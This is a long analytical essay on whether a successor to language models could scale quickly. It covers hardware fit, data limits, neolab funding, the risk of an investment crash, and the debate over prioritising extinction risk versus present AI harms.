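Byrnes's argument depends on an idea that works on a small machine, and the history of language models offers little precedent for one. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of the improvement, Gundlach and colleagues trained small models and removed one innovation at a time. Together, the innovations they tested made training less than ten times as efficient, and they estimate that others in the literature added less than another factor of ten.

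Most of the rest seems to have come from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time, with the transformer. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a modern transformer to reach a fairly easy standard of prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that by 2023 the change of design alone had reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 352. That is a long extrapolation, because their largest model was about 1/6,000 the size of GPT-3. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly found that the advances that depended on scale, which tended to be the most important, did nothing for a small model or made it slightly worse.

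Byrnes can answer that the successor he expects would be a different learning algorithm, so results from language models don't apply to it. He notes that LSTMs and transformers already follow different scaling curves. They do, but transformers pulled ahead as scale increased, whereas he expects a successor to perform spectacularly on a gaming GPU.

The same findings support Alexander's argument in one way and weaken it in another. If good ideas look mediocre in small trials, researchers will discard some of them, and discovery will take longer. But large machines are now common enough for researchers to test more ideas at scale, and a method that first succeeds on a large machine needs less scaling up afterward. Some of the time once spent on scaling up would then become part of the discovery time.

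### The hardware lottery

The overhang argument assumes that a successor can use the chips. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) coined the title phrase for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. She argues that such lotteries have delayed progress by making good ideas look like failures. For example, researchers knew how to train neural networks with several layers by 1986, but large ones became practical only when researchers could run them on graphics chips developed for video games.

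That example also supports Alexander. Suitable hardware for neural networks took decades to arrive, but deep learning had a hardware overhang because gamers had already paid for the development of graphics chips.

AI chips multiply large tables of numbers quickly by doing a huge number of identical operations at once. This suits most neural networks. A method made up of many short steps, each depending on the last, would leave most of the chip idle, as would a network that used a few of its connections at a time in an unpredictable pattern. Hooker warned that as chips become more specialised, trying approaches they don't suit gets more expensive.

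*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies her warning to text diffusion, which drafts a whole passage and refines it repeatedly instead of writing one piece after another. It suggests that such methods might be better in the long run but lose out because the hardware suits transformers. Developers already train text diffusion models on ordinary AI chips, so this isn't a very worrying example.

A successor that learns continually could be harder to run efficiently on this hardware. Running a language model is cheap partly because many users share one set of weights, which the chip can fetch from memory once and use for a large group of requests. If each copy changed its own weights as it learned, the chip would have to fetch a different set for each one. It might then spend most of its time waiting for memory, unless the changes were small enough to store separately from the shared weights.

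Capacity figures would overstate what such a method could use. H100-equivalents compare chips by their theoretical rate of 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls an imperfect proxy. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* therefore adds memory and the links between chips. On that measure, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than raw computing power did. The extra growth reflects improvements in what language models need from chips, so a successor with other needs might not benefit.

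The two best-known critics of language models, though, have proposed successors that fit existing hardware quite well. LeCun's world models are deep neural networks, as language models are. The symbolic part of a hybrid like Marcus's could run on the ordinary processors that data centres also contain. A method modelled closely on the brain is harder to judge, because neurons fire at irregular times and store information where they use it.

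If a promising method ran badly on existing chips, companies could design new ones for it. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can influence hardware as well as adapt to it, and recommends writing algorithms for new kinds of chip before they are widely available. A new design typically needs two or three years to reach customers in large numbers. It could soon after that provide more computing capacity than all earlier chips combined, because when capacity grows 2.5 times a year, 60% of it is less than a year old and 84% is less than two years old.

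This turnover also weakens the objection that today's chips will be obsolete by the time a successor arrives. Epoch AI finds that older generations of Nvidia chips tend to make up less than half of the total about four years after their introduction. This is mainly because companies keep buying newer and faster ones, and the overhang grows as long as they do. Ageing would matter if a crash stopped the buying and the successor came ten years later. The buildings and power lines would probably still be useful, but most of the chips would not.

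### When the data has to come from the physical world

A successor might learn mainly by handling objects or running laboratory experiments. More processors would not make a robot's arm move or cells grow any faster, so the hardware built for language models would help much less.

The likely delay depends mostly on how efficiently the method learns. A person awake for 16 hours a day accumulates about 175,000 hours of experience in 30 years. A thousand robots working the same hours would collect that much in eleven days. A method that learned as efficiently as a person would therefore hardly be short of data, even with a modest fleet of robots.

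But AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much practice as a human professional to master StarCraft II. If a robot needed 2,500 times as much experience as a person, a fleet of 10,000 would take seven and a half years to collect it. A fleet of 100,000 would take nine months, but somebody would have to build the robots, find useful work for them and repair them. Simulations could replace some of the experience, and if they were good enough, the limit would again be computing power. Nobody can yet simulate a cluttered kitchen or a living cell well enough to replace all real-world experience.

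### Three imagined successors

The table gives rough scale-up times for three kinds of successor. The last column adjusts the earlier constant-rate estimate, a 32% chance of finding one missing idea as big as the transformer within five years, for a scale-up time in the middle of each range.

| Successor | What takes the time | Likely scale-up time | Chance of dangerous scale by the end of 2031 |
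|---|---|---|---|
| Runs well on today's chips | New software, failed experiments, a few large training runs | 1 to 2 years | 24% |
| Runs badly on today's chips | Designing, making and installing new chips | 3 to 5 years | 7% |
| Limited by physical data | Building robots or laboratories and waiting for results | 5 to 10 years | Close to zero |

The transition to a successor that runs well on today's chips could take anywhere from five months, the time rivals took to copy reasoning models, to two years or more, the time OpenAI took to get from GPT-3 to ChatGPT. Companies now have more researchers, and coding agents to help write the software, but they would have to relearn much of what they take for granted about transformers. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* expected a comparable transition to take six months to a few years, with some chance of it taking closer to a decade.

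For a successor that runs badly on existing chips, the range allows two or three years to develop a new chip and another one or two to install enough of them. A rich company might use existing chips instead of waiting. If a million H100-equivalents can handle three dozen runs on the scale of GPT-4, a method that used them at 3% of their normal efficiency could still complete one. Poor fit would therefore cause a long delay only if it were extreme, or if the method needed far more computing power than GPT-4 did.

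The range for physical data is the least certain because it depends on how quickly the successor learns. LeCun's world models could belong in the first row or the last. They would run well on today's chips and could learn a lot from existing video, but if they also needed years of acting in the world, the data centres would not save much time.

A long scale-up reduces the risk much more over the next five years than over the next twenty. Under the same assumptions, a four-year scale-up cuts the chance of a dangerous successor by the end of 2031 from 32% to 7%, but the chance of one within twenty years only from 79% to 71%.

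## Would the money and the researchers move to a successor?

How soon a successor arrives depends partly on how many people look for it and how much they can spend. A stall in language models would change both, but predictions differ on the direction. One is that companies and researchers who can get no further with language models will turn to other ideas, which will speed up the search. The other is that investors will decide AI was a bubble, and the money and many of the people will leave the field.

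### "A few months of confusion"

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander says he thinks the leading companies won't risk a new method while scaling still works. If scaling stopped working, he expects "a few months of confusion" while the companies tried the proposals they already had until one succeeded.

The two halves of this prediction don't fit together very well. A company that has avoided a method for years won't know much about making it work, and trying it properly could take longer than a few months. The nearest precedent is the stall in OpenAI's pretraining, which hardly improved for almost three years after GPT-4. OpenAI made up for it by training models to reason, so the money and the people did move to another idea, as Alexander would expect. But that idea was an extra stage of training for language models, and the first reasoning model still came out eighteen months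 after GPT-4.

Some of the money has already moved, before any stall, which is better evidence for his prediction. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, announced a $1.03 billion funding round in March 2026 (*Official launch*, 2026). Its backers included Nvidia, Toyota, Samsung and Temasek, Singapore's state investment company. The company had about a dozen employees, according to Oreskovic (2026) in *Meta’s ex AI boss is convinced his former employer is betting on…*, and investors valued it at $3.5 billion before the new money.

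AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, expected the company to need about a year to produce anything usable in a product. *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* (Becher, 2026) lists healthcare, robotics, wearable devices and industrial automation as its first markets. AMI also plans to publish its research, so other companies could build on it. In an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, LeCun said that "at the very best", people might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path towards human-level intelligence. So even the founder of the best-known alternative to large language models doesn't expect it to reach human level in the near term.

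### How much money goes to other ideas?

Investors call companies like AMI "neolabs", meaning start-ups, usually founded by well-known researchers, that put research before products. Estimates of their number and funding depend on the definition. The venture capital firm Leonis Capital counted 119 of them, which had raised $94.3 billion since 2024, mostly without any revenue, according to a translation of its report in 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026). Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* counts just over 40, with $40 billion between them, and attributes $15 billion of that to those pursuing general intelligence. Radical owns stakes in several such companies, so it has a reason to make the trend look important.

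Not all of this money pays for a search for a successor. Most of the table's figures come from FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, a set of forecasts for six of the richest neolabs. The updated figure for Discovery Loop, former Google engineer Jeff Dean's company, comes from Stanciuc (2026), *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*. The table also adds two smaller companies, with funding figures from Low (2026) and from Kahn (2026), *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*.

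| Company | Money raised | What it is trying to build |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | About $8 billion | "A safe superintelligence", by a method it hasn't disclosed |
| Reflection AI | About $4.6 billion | Models that anyone can download |
| Thinking Machines | More than $2 billion | Models and tools for businesses |
| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion | AI that runs experiments |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | A system that learns from its own experience |
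| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion | World models |
| Flapping Airplanes | $180 million | A method that doesn't depend on ever larger scale |
| Adaption Labs | $50 million | Models that need less computing power and keep learning |

Ineffable is the most radical of these. Its founder, David Silver, led much of Google DeepMind's work on programs that taught themselves to play games. Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that his system will discover everything through its own experience, with no pretraining. Flapping Airplanes also rejects the usual approach. One of its investors writes in GV's *Better Wings* that the next leap "won't come from a bigger cluster". Adaption's founder, Sara Hooker, wrote the essay on the hardware lottery.

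Ineffable, AMI and Flapping Airplanes account for about $2.3 billion of the $18 billion in the table. Thinking Machines and Reflection have released models that compete on the usual rankings, and FutureSearch expects Discovery Loop to rely mostly on other companies' models. It is unclear what Safe Superintelligence is working on.

These sums are tiny beside what the large companies spend. Five of them will put up to $828 billion into infrastructure in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). AMI's whole funding round would cover about eleven hours of that spending, and the $15 billion in Radical's count would cover less than a week. This overstates the gap a little, because the infrastructure also serves ordinary cloud customers. The gap in computing power is similarly wide. FutureSearch's median forecast gives AMI 28 megawatts at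 the end of 2028, while OpenAI's Stargate project is heading towards ten gigawatts, about 350 times as much.

A comparison with the past is less discouraging. OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $5.3 billion in the seven years between OpenAI's founding and ChatGPT, according to Radical Ventures. The neolabs pursuing general intelligence have raised nearly three times as much. Researchers and experiments cost more now, and the $5.3 billion doesn't include what Google spent developing the transformer. Even so, at least some labs can probably afford to try a different approach.

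Investors can find these companies worth backing even if they think a plateau in language models is unlikely. Radical points out that most of the companies will fail, but that a single success might pay for an investor's whole portfolio. FutureSearch therefore reads too much into the investments when it says that anyone who backs these companies must expect a plateau, because otherwise OpenAI or Anthropic will get to superintelligence first.

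The incumbents are also taking risks on new paradigms, despite Alexander's view that they won't. Amazon and the investment arms of the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD joined a €267 million round for Odyssey, which builds world models, according to The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026). Nvidia has also invested in AMI, and Google in Ineffable. If one of these start-ups' methods worked, some of the richest companies in the world would already own part of the start-up and supply its chips, so they could fund it much faster than new investors could.

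### Why investors might leave altogether

LeCun has an alternative to sell and would presumably welcome the first outcome. He has also warned of the second, which would be unlikely to help him sell it. In June 2026 he said that AI companies were losing money because the cost of running their services wasn't falling fast enough, so investors were in effect paying for most people's use. TechSpot quotes him as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic would have to raise prices or cut costs, "or there's going to be a big bubble explosion".

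Marcus has long been associated with the same fear. The announcement for a podcast with him, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Could an Alternative AI Save Us From a Bubble?* (2025), describes OpenAI as worth half a trillion dollars while losing billions every month. It says venture capitalists are betting on general intelligence and have no sound business plan to invest in. Marcus wants the field to give up language models and start over, which would also need funding.

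Whether investors would fund a successor depends on why they invested in language models. LeCun said at Brown that hundreds of billions of dollars rest on the expectation that language models will reach human-level intelligence. Investors who bought shares for that reason would lose a great deal if the models fell short. Others bought shares because businesses pay for coding agents, and those customers wouldn't leave just because the models fell short of human-level intelligence.

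The size of the commitments makes disappointment more dangerous. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in 凤凰网's *3万亿美元AI豪赌* (2026). About $1.3 trillion is for leases and $1.9 trillion for other purchases. Alphabet's share is over $1 trillion, nearly eight times what it was a year earlier. Meta's is over $800 billion. Slightly less than half of that is rent on data centres whose leases haven't started, which Meta will pay over as long as 30 years.

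Not all of the $3 trillion is for AI. Meta's figure includes some consumer hardware, for example, and Alphabet's and Amazon's include licences for content. But the total leaves out the companies' existing leases and debts. Free cash flow, the cash a business has left after paying for its operations, buildings and equipment, has turned negative at Alphabet and Meta, two of the most profitable companies in history. Oracle doesn't expect its own to recover until 2028.

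A company that has borrowed or signed long leases to build has to keep paying when its prospects worsen, whereas one that builds with spare cash can stop. For example, a company with $100 billion of revenue might spend $70 billion on rent, interest and running costs that it can't avoid, and $30 billion on research. If revenue falls by a fifth, only $10 billion remains for research, which has to shrink by two thirds unless someone lends the company more. Lenders will be least willing to do that just when revenue has fallen. A modest disappointment could therefore force deep cuts to research, and a risky new method with no customers would be an obvious candidate.

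Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana shows how hard it can be for a company to back out of a data centre lease. Meta agreed to rent it for four years from 2029, with options to extend to 20, but also promised to make up bondholders' losses if it doesn't stay for the full 20 years. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 took these details from an analysis in *The Wall Street Journal*, which found that nine technology companies owed $1.2 trillion on leases that hadn't started, about four times as much as a year earlier.

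The alternatives would have little protection in a crash, because much of their money comes from the same boom. Nvidia invests in neolabs more often than any other company, according to Radical, and it supplied $5 billion of Safe Superintelligence's $8 billion. If chip orders collapsed, Nvidia would have much less to invest. Venture capitalists who had just lost heavily on OpenAI might also be unwilling to fund other kinds of AI, such as world models.

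Governments and industrial companies may be steadier funders. Ineffable has money from the British government's Sovereign AI fund, and AMI has money from Temasek and Bpifrance, the French public investment bank. In the report that 新浪科技 carried, Leonis thinks it less likely that the neolabs will collapse completely than that venture, corporate and state money will each move to the projects that suit it. That would favour AMI and Ineffable, but Leonis is an investor and may be inclined to prefer this forecast.

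### What would survive a crash?

Data centres remain when their owners go bankrupt. The owner of an empty one has already spent the construction money, so it makes sense to accept any rent that covers electricity and upkeep. After the dot-com crash, fibre-optic networks sold for a small fraction of what they had cost to build, and cheap bandwidth helped the next generation of internet companies.

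AI companies already rent computing power from their rivals. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI, agreed to provide Google with computing power for $920 million a month, according to Stocktwits' *Yann LeCun Calls Elon Musk’s xAI ‘Kind Of A Failure’*. FutureSearch reports that Reflection pays SpaceX $150 million a month and that either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. AMI's entire $1.03 billion would cover Reflection's rent for about seven months, or for almost three years if a crash cut rents by 80%.

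So a crash would make computing power cheap and money scarce, the reverse of the present. Radical Ventures says that a lack of guaranteed access to computing power holds neolabs back more than a lack of capital. A small company that raised money just before a crash could do very well, provided it didn't need to raise more soon.

Even before the chips grow old, a successor could use only the data centres that companies had finished. Much of the $3 trillion is for things that don't exist yet, and a company in trouble would try hard to cancel them.

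The search for new ideas might continue with much less money. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio did much of the groundwork for deep learning when neural networks were unfashionable and grants were small. They could do this because their experiments ran on ordinary computers. A method whose advantages appear only at large scale would be harder to find on a small budget, though low prices for rented computing hardware would help.

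If one idea as big as the transformer is missing, the rough constant-rate estimate used earlier gives a 32% chance of finding it within five years. A slump that halved the effort spent looking for it for three years, followed by a full recovery, would lower that chance to 24%. If a stall instead led to twice the effort for all five years, the chance would rise to 54%. These figures probably exaggerate the effects because they assume that discoveries rise in proportion to effort, when extra researchers partly repeat one another's work.

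### Does the boom hold other ideas back?

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, argued on a podcast in 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards general intelligence by perhaps five to ten years. His reasons were that language models had drawn attention and talent away from everything else, and that the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their most important research. LeCun makes a similar complaint. He called Silicon Valley "completely hypnotized" by current models and gave this as a reason for basing AMI in Paris (Dave Smith, 2025, *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation*).

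Byrnes relies on the same trade-off between scaling and the search for new ideas when he warns that a pause in training ever larger models could backfire. The movement of researchers gives Chollet's argument mixed support. According to Stanford University's AI Index, about 71% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2022, compared with about 41% in 2011. Industry has also become a harder place to do open-ended research. Radical Ventures says OpenAI and its rivals were well-funded research sandboxes before ChatGPT and have since become product companies fighting for market share.

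But that change has driven people out as well. More than 40 founders of neolabs came from DeepMind, more than from the other three leading laboratories in Radical's count combined. The Associated Press's *‘Godmother of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026) describes Louis Castricato, who was in his eighth year of studying language models at Brown when he quit to build world models for video games. He felt that the fundamental research on language models was over and said, "Now it's just applications." Applications were progressing fast at the time, so researchers can evidently lose interest in language models without a plateau.

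The neolabs also crowd out some research. Low reports that their recruiting has drawn promising students away from universities, where researchers can pursue unfashionable ideas without having to impress an investor. The movement to neolabs can also reverse. Of the ten best-funded generative AI start-ups at the beginning of 2024, three have since gone bankrupt, lost their teams to a larger company or become shells, according to S&P Global (2026). In Radical's gloomy scenario for neolabs, their staff return to the big companies for ten times the pay, and presumably to work on language models.

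The number of researchers working on AI other than large language models may have grown even if their share of the field has shrunk. If the AI workforce has grown by 11% a year since 2017, the rate Davidson assumed in his forecasts, it is now about two and a half times as large. Hardly anyone worked on large language models in 2017, so at that rate more people work on other kinds of AI now than did then, unless language models occupy more than about 60% of all AI researchers. However, many of those people will be improving weather forecasts or medical scans rather than looking for general intelligence.

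Chollet's complaint about secrecy may be the stronger half of his case. When a company keeps a failed experiment to itself, its competitors can waste months repeating it, and hiring more people doesn't solve that problem. AMI has promised to publish, which would help a little.

Anyone who accepts the crowding-out argument should find a stall less comforting. On Chollet's account, language models have delayed the search for better ideas by absorbing the best people. If he is right, a widely recognized stall would end that delay by freeing those people to work on other approaches.

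### Which kind of stall leads where

Alexander's prediction fits a stall in ability that doesn't reduce revenue. Suppose the models stopped improving next year but programmers kept paying for them. The companies would still have income, and their products would soon be hard to tell apart, so each would have a strong motive to find something the others lacked. They would also have less reason to use their research chips for larger versions of the same model. "A few months" still looks optimistic for a new basic method, but serious work on several could begin that quickly.

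A shortfall in revenue could cause the crash even if models kept improving, because customers might still pay too little to cover the leases. Research on language models would then suffer along with everything else, and any delay would come from the companies' debts rather than from technical limits. The search for a successor would suffer most if a visible technical failure came just as the largest payments fell due, because investors would lose faith in the technology and the companies would have no cash of their own to replace the lost investment.

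A gradual slowdown fits neither prediction. If scores rose by a little less each year, managers could keep hoping that the next model would do better, and they would want to use the data centres they were paying for. Nobody would panic, and few people would move to a successor. A critic who hopes for a long delay should probably prefer a gradual slowdown to a sudden stop.

Language models could also keep improving without leading to general intelligence, and this version of the critics' view best fits the evidence of 2026. While revenue and scores kept rising, the large companies would have no obvious reason to change course. The search for a successor would then depend on the few billion dollars and few hundred people that had already moved away from language models.

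## Should attention move to present harms?

The popular argument ends with the claim that attention should move to present harms. That claim is a judgement about priorities, and it could be wrong even if the critics are right about the technology and a catastrophe before 2032 is unlikely.

### The case for putting present harms first

The software company Epic makes a tool that warns hospitals when a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own checks, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. These failures affect real patients, and an obvious part of the remedy is to have someone independent test such tools before doctors rely on them, which can't be done for AI systems that haven't been invented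 yet.

Four AI researchers turned this contrast into a general argument in the magazine *Noema* in 2023. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write that the unknowns grow exponentially as forecasts reach further ahead, which makes it impractical to plan around them. Governments pass only so many laws a year, and funders have to choose what to support. The essay compares extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, which could also end humanity but gets little money because it is so unlikely. It concludes that research on extinction should continue but shouldn't be a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war.

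AlgorithmWatch is a group that investigates the social effects of automated decisions. In its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that human extinction is a convenient risk for a company to worry about, because its profits continue if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. The company can look responsible by paying for research on that risk, while a discrimination lawsuit would cost it money now.

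This complaint became more common after the Anthropic resignation in September 2026. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, wanted readers to look at data centres and AI in war. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction a story that the industry had imposed. *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026) quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, in its title.

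But companies can profit from calm as well as from fear. In July the head of Nvidia, which sells most AI chips, told Washington not to fall for "science fiction" about AI, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026). If a company's interest discredits the warnings, it ought to discredit the reassurance too, so asking who benefits doesn't help much in judging either.

The asteroid comparison has a different problem, since it works only if the probability of catastrophe is tiny. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial against further doomsday talk, relies on the ordinary risk-management principle that the worse an accident would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. With the illustrative values used earlier, a dead end still left a 2.5% risk of catastrophe over five years. If a catastrophe killed two billion people, the expected toll at that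 risk would be 50 million deaths, compared with 20,000 at a risk of one in 100,000.

Both the *Noema* essay and AlgorithmWatch object to calculations of this kind, mainly because some versions treat extinction as infinitely bad, or count so many future generations that present harms seem negligible. That objection is sound, but it doesn't apply to a calculation that counts only people alive now. AlgorithmWatch also objects to false precision, which is a problem here because the 2.5% came from guesses.

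Priorities should depend on how much a little more effort would reduce a risk, not just on the risk's size. The case for working on present harms is good by that measure, because people know how to audit an AI tool used in a hospital. If nobody knew how to lower the risk of a later catastrophe at all, money would do more good spent on such audits, even if the later risk were much larger.

But this supports giving more attention to present harms, and most people worried about catastrophe would agree. *Moving* attention from catastrophe to present harms makes sense only if the total amount of attention is fixed, the two problems need different measures, and preparation for catastrophe can wait.

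### Does fear of extinction crowd out other fears?

The best evidence on public attention is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. Each participant saw either five news items about extinction, five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, five about benefits, or none. The items were real headlines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across groups.

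The extinction headlines modestly raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause existential disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the February experiment and by 0.25 in the June one. Ratings of immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in February and 0.12 in June, although the June rise could have been chance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. If people had only a fixed amount of fear to divide between risks, their ratings of immediate harms should have fallen.

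One result gave some support to the view that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, with a corrected p-value of 0.051, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The result did not hold up in June, when a larger sample showed a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Participants in every June group also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

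*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* takes this to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. Her caution is right, because the experiments measured what people think straight after reading five headlines. Participants can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a Senate committee has limited time for hearings and a newspaper has limited space on its front page. Years of coverage might also distract people from present harms even if five headlines don't.

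At the end of 2023, Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, looked beyond surveys for evidence that warnings about extinction that spring and summer had distracted people from AI's present harms. He disclosed that he was closer to the people giving the warnings. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, still covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and liability. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much a year as its 2021 grant. However, three of the four sessions on risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit were about subjects related to extinction.

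Grunewald also compared Google searches about existential risk with searches for fourteen topics and people connected with present harms. He could detect no effect for ten of them. Two seemed to gain from interest in existential risk and two seemed to lose, with copyright losing the most. He considered each piece of evidence weak. All of it is also hard to interpret because interest in AI of every kind was growing fast that year, so present harms could have gained attention and still received less than they would have without the interest in existential risk.

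The American record since then suggests that a shortage of legislators' time isn't the main obstacle to AI legislation. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the lack of progress to an elusive consensus and a president who opposed regulation. Two weeks later the Speaker of the House promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Because Congress was passing laws on neither extinction nor discrimination, work on the first is unlikely to have displaced a law on the second.

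Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Years of talk about extinction, they write, have not produced sustained public pressure. People who want AI companies under control because they fear extinction may therefore do better to talk about these nearer harms.

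### Measures that serve both purposes

How much the two agendas compete also depends on what each would have governments do. A good deal of it is the same.

| Measure | Use against present harms | Use against a later catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory incident reports | Show which products fail, and whom they hurt | Show early cases of AI escaping control |
| Testing by outsiders | Finds biased or unsafe products | Finds dangerous abilities before release |
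| Liability for damage | Compensates victims | Rewards caution, though no company could pay for a catastrophe |
| No autonomous AI in critical systems | Prevents accidents in power, water and hospitals | Closes one route to disaster |
| Assessments of effects on people's rights | Reveal discrimination and surveillance | Little direct use |
| Limits on releasing models for anyone to download | Can hinder outside scrutiny and competition | Keep dangerous models from spreading |
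| Secrecy about new algorithms | None, and it makes companies harder to check | May delay a dangerous successor |

In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) reached a similar list despite disagreeing about whether AI would transform the world within a few years or change it gradually over decades. Both sides supported openness from developers, independent audits, a government able to track developments in AI, and keeping AI from running critical systems by itself.

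The conflicts near the bottom of the table are real. Richards and colleagues give the example of limits on open release, which make sense for stopping an AI from spreading beyond human control but could hinder transparency and help monopolies. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay critical of the gradualist view, oliviahelens summarises that view's policy advice as a warning that drastic measures against superintelligence will make matters worse if AI turns out to be ordinary. Even a measure that serves both aims can force a choice between them in practice, since a testing body with fifty staff has to decide whether they spend the month on hiring software or on pathogens.

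Still, the shared measures are most of what either side could hope to pass soon, and supporting them doesn't require a forecast. The table suggests that a government focused only on present harms would adopt the measures in the upper rows but would have no reason to look for dangerous abilities that hadn't yet hurt anyone. This counts against the *Noema* essay's claim that putting extinction first may hamper work on known harms, while focusing on known harms doesn't hamper work on extinction risk.

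Marcus doubts that AI will cause human extinction, but he still worries about other serious harms. The day before he told Anderson Cooper's viewers to relax about 2030, he published *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026). "My p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high," he wrote, and he warned of AI-made pathogens, wars that disinformation starts or worsens, and hacks that destroy infrastructure. In the earlier formula, these risks belong to b, the risk from AI that falls short of general intelligence. He wants companies to stop building untrustworthy AI, or at least stop deploying it, until they can make it reliable. This is a more drastic remedy than many people who fear extinction have requested.

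Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also reject the choice between the two agendas, but they propose a different response. They expect capable models to remain widely available whatever the leading companies do, so they want to make societies better able to withstand harm. They call this resilience and consider it the most neglected defence against AI risk. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, suggests it is neglected because everybody benefits from being able to respond well to a disaster, but a few organisations bear the cost. He proposes borrowing from nuclear safety and pandemic planning, with advance commitments from companies, shared procedures and a permanent forum for coordination. Resilience would serve both agendas, since a hospital that can run for a week without its software is safer from both a bad update this winter and a hostile AI in 2040.

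### How long does preparation take?

Someone could accept all this and still postpone the measures that address only the later danger until that danger is closer. Whether this is safe depends on how long the measures take to put in place.

Marcus testified to the US Senate in May 2023 and came away optimistic because the senators seemed to want to act. In September 2026, more than three years later, he wrote that nothing substantial had gone to a vote. Laws that do pass can also take years to come into force. The European Commission proposed its General Data Protection Regulation in January 2012, and the rules began to apply in May 2018.

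The table assumes that a law takes six years and that a regulator needs another four to hire people and learn its job. Safety research is much harder to time. Marcus complains that a decade of work, with funding he puts close to a billion dollars, has not produced a demonstrated solution to the core problem. Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, says there is no plan yet for a superintelligence. The estimate of fifteen years for safety research is therefore a guess, and perhaps a hopeful one. The table also assumes, as in the opening example, that language models would otherwise have become dangerous in four years.

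| Reprieve | Dangerous AI arrives in | Law (6 years) | Working regulator (10 years) | Safety research (15 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 9 years | 3 years to spare | 1 year late | 6 years late |
| 10 years | 14 years | 8 years to spare | 4 years to spare | 1 year late |
| 30 years | 34 years | 28 years to spare | 24 years to spare | 19 years to spare |

Only the last row gives much support to waiting, and few of the critics are in it. In 2025 Marcus put general intelligence eight to fifteen years away, which is roughly the range of the upper two rows. Nobody will know early on which row is right. Someone who thinks general intelligence will most likely take thirty years, but sees a one in five chance that it takes five, should want the research to have started already.

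One argument for waiting is that safety research on language models may be useless for a successor that works differently. Critics who are sure that language models are a dead end should expect some of today's work to be wasted. This gives them a reason to hold back part of the research money, or to spend it on the kind of AI they expect to come next, as Byrnes does. He thinks people should be "working frantically" on the problem even if transformative AI were known to be many decades off. Laws about reporting and testing don't share the research's weakness, because they need not mention how a system works.

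Richards and colleagues would wait for "natural checkpoints" on any path to extinction, such as a fully automated supply chain for chips or governments building autonomous weapons of mass destruction. At each one, people would see that the danger had become more pressing and could step in. This is sensible, and it answers the complaint that critics of AI risk never say what would change their minds. But a checkpoint has to leave enough time to respond before the danger arrives. If the supply chain became fully automated two years before AI could do without us, a law begun at that point that took six years to put in place would come four years too late. Someone also needs the authority to intervene at the checkpoint, and that authority has to be granted in advance.

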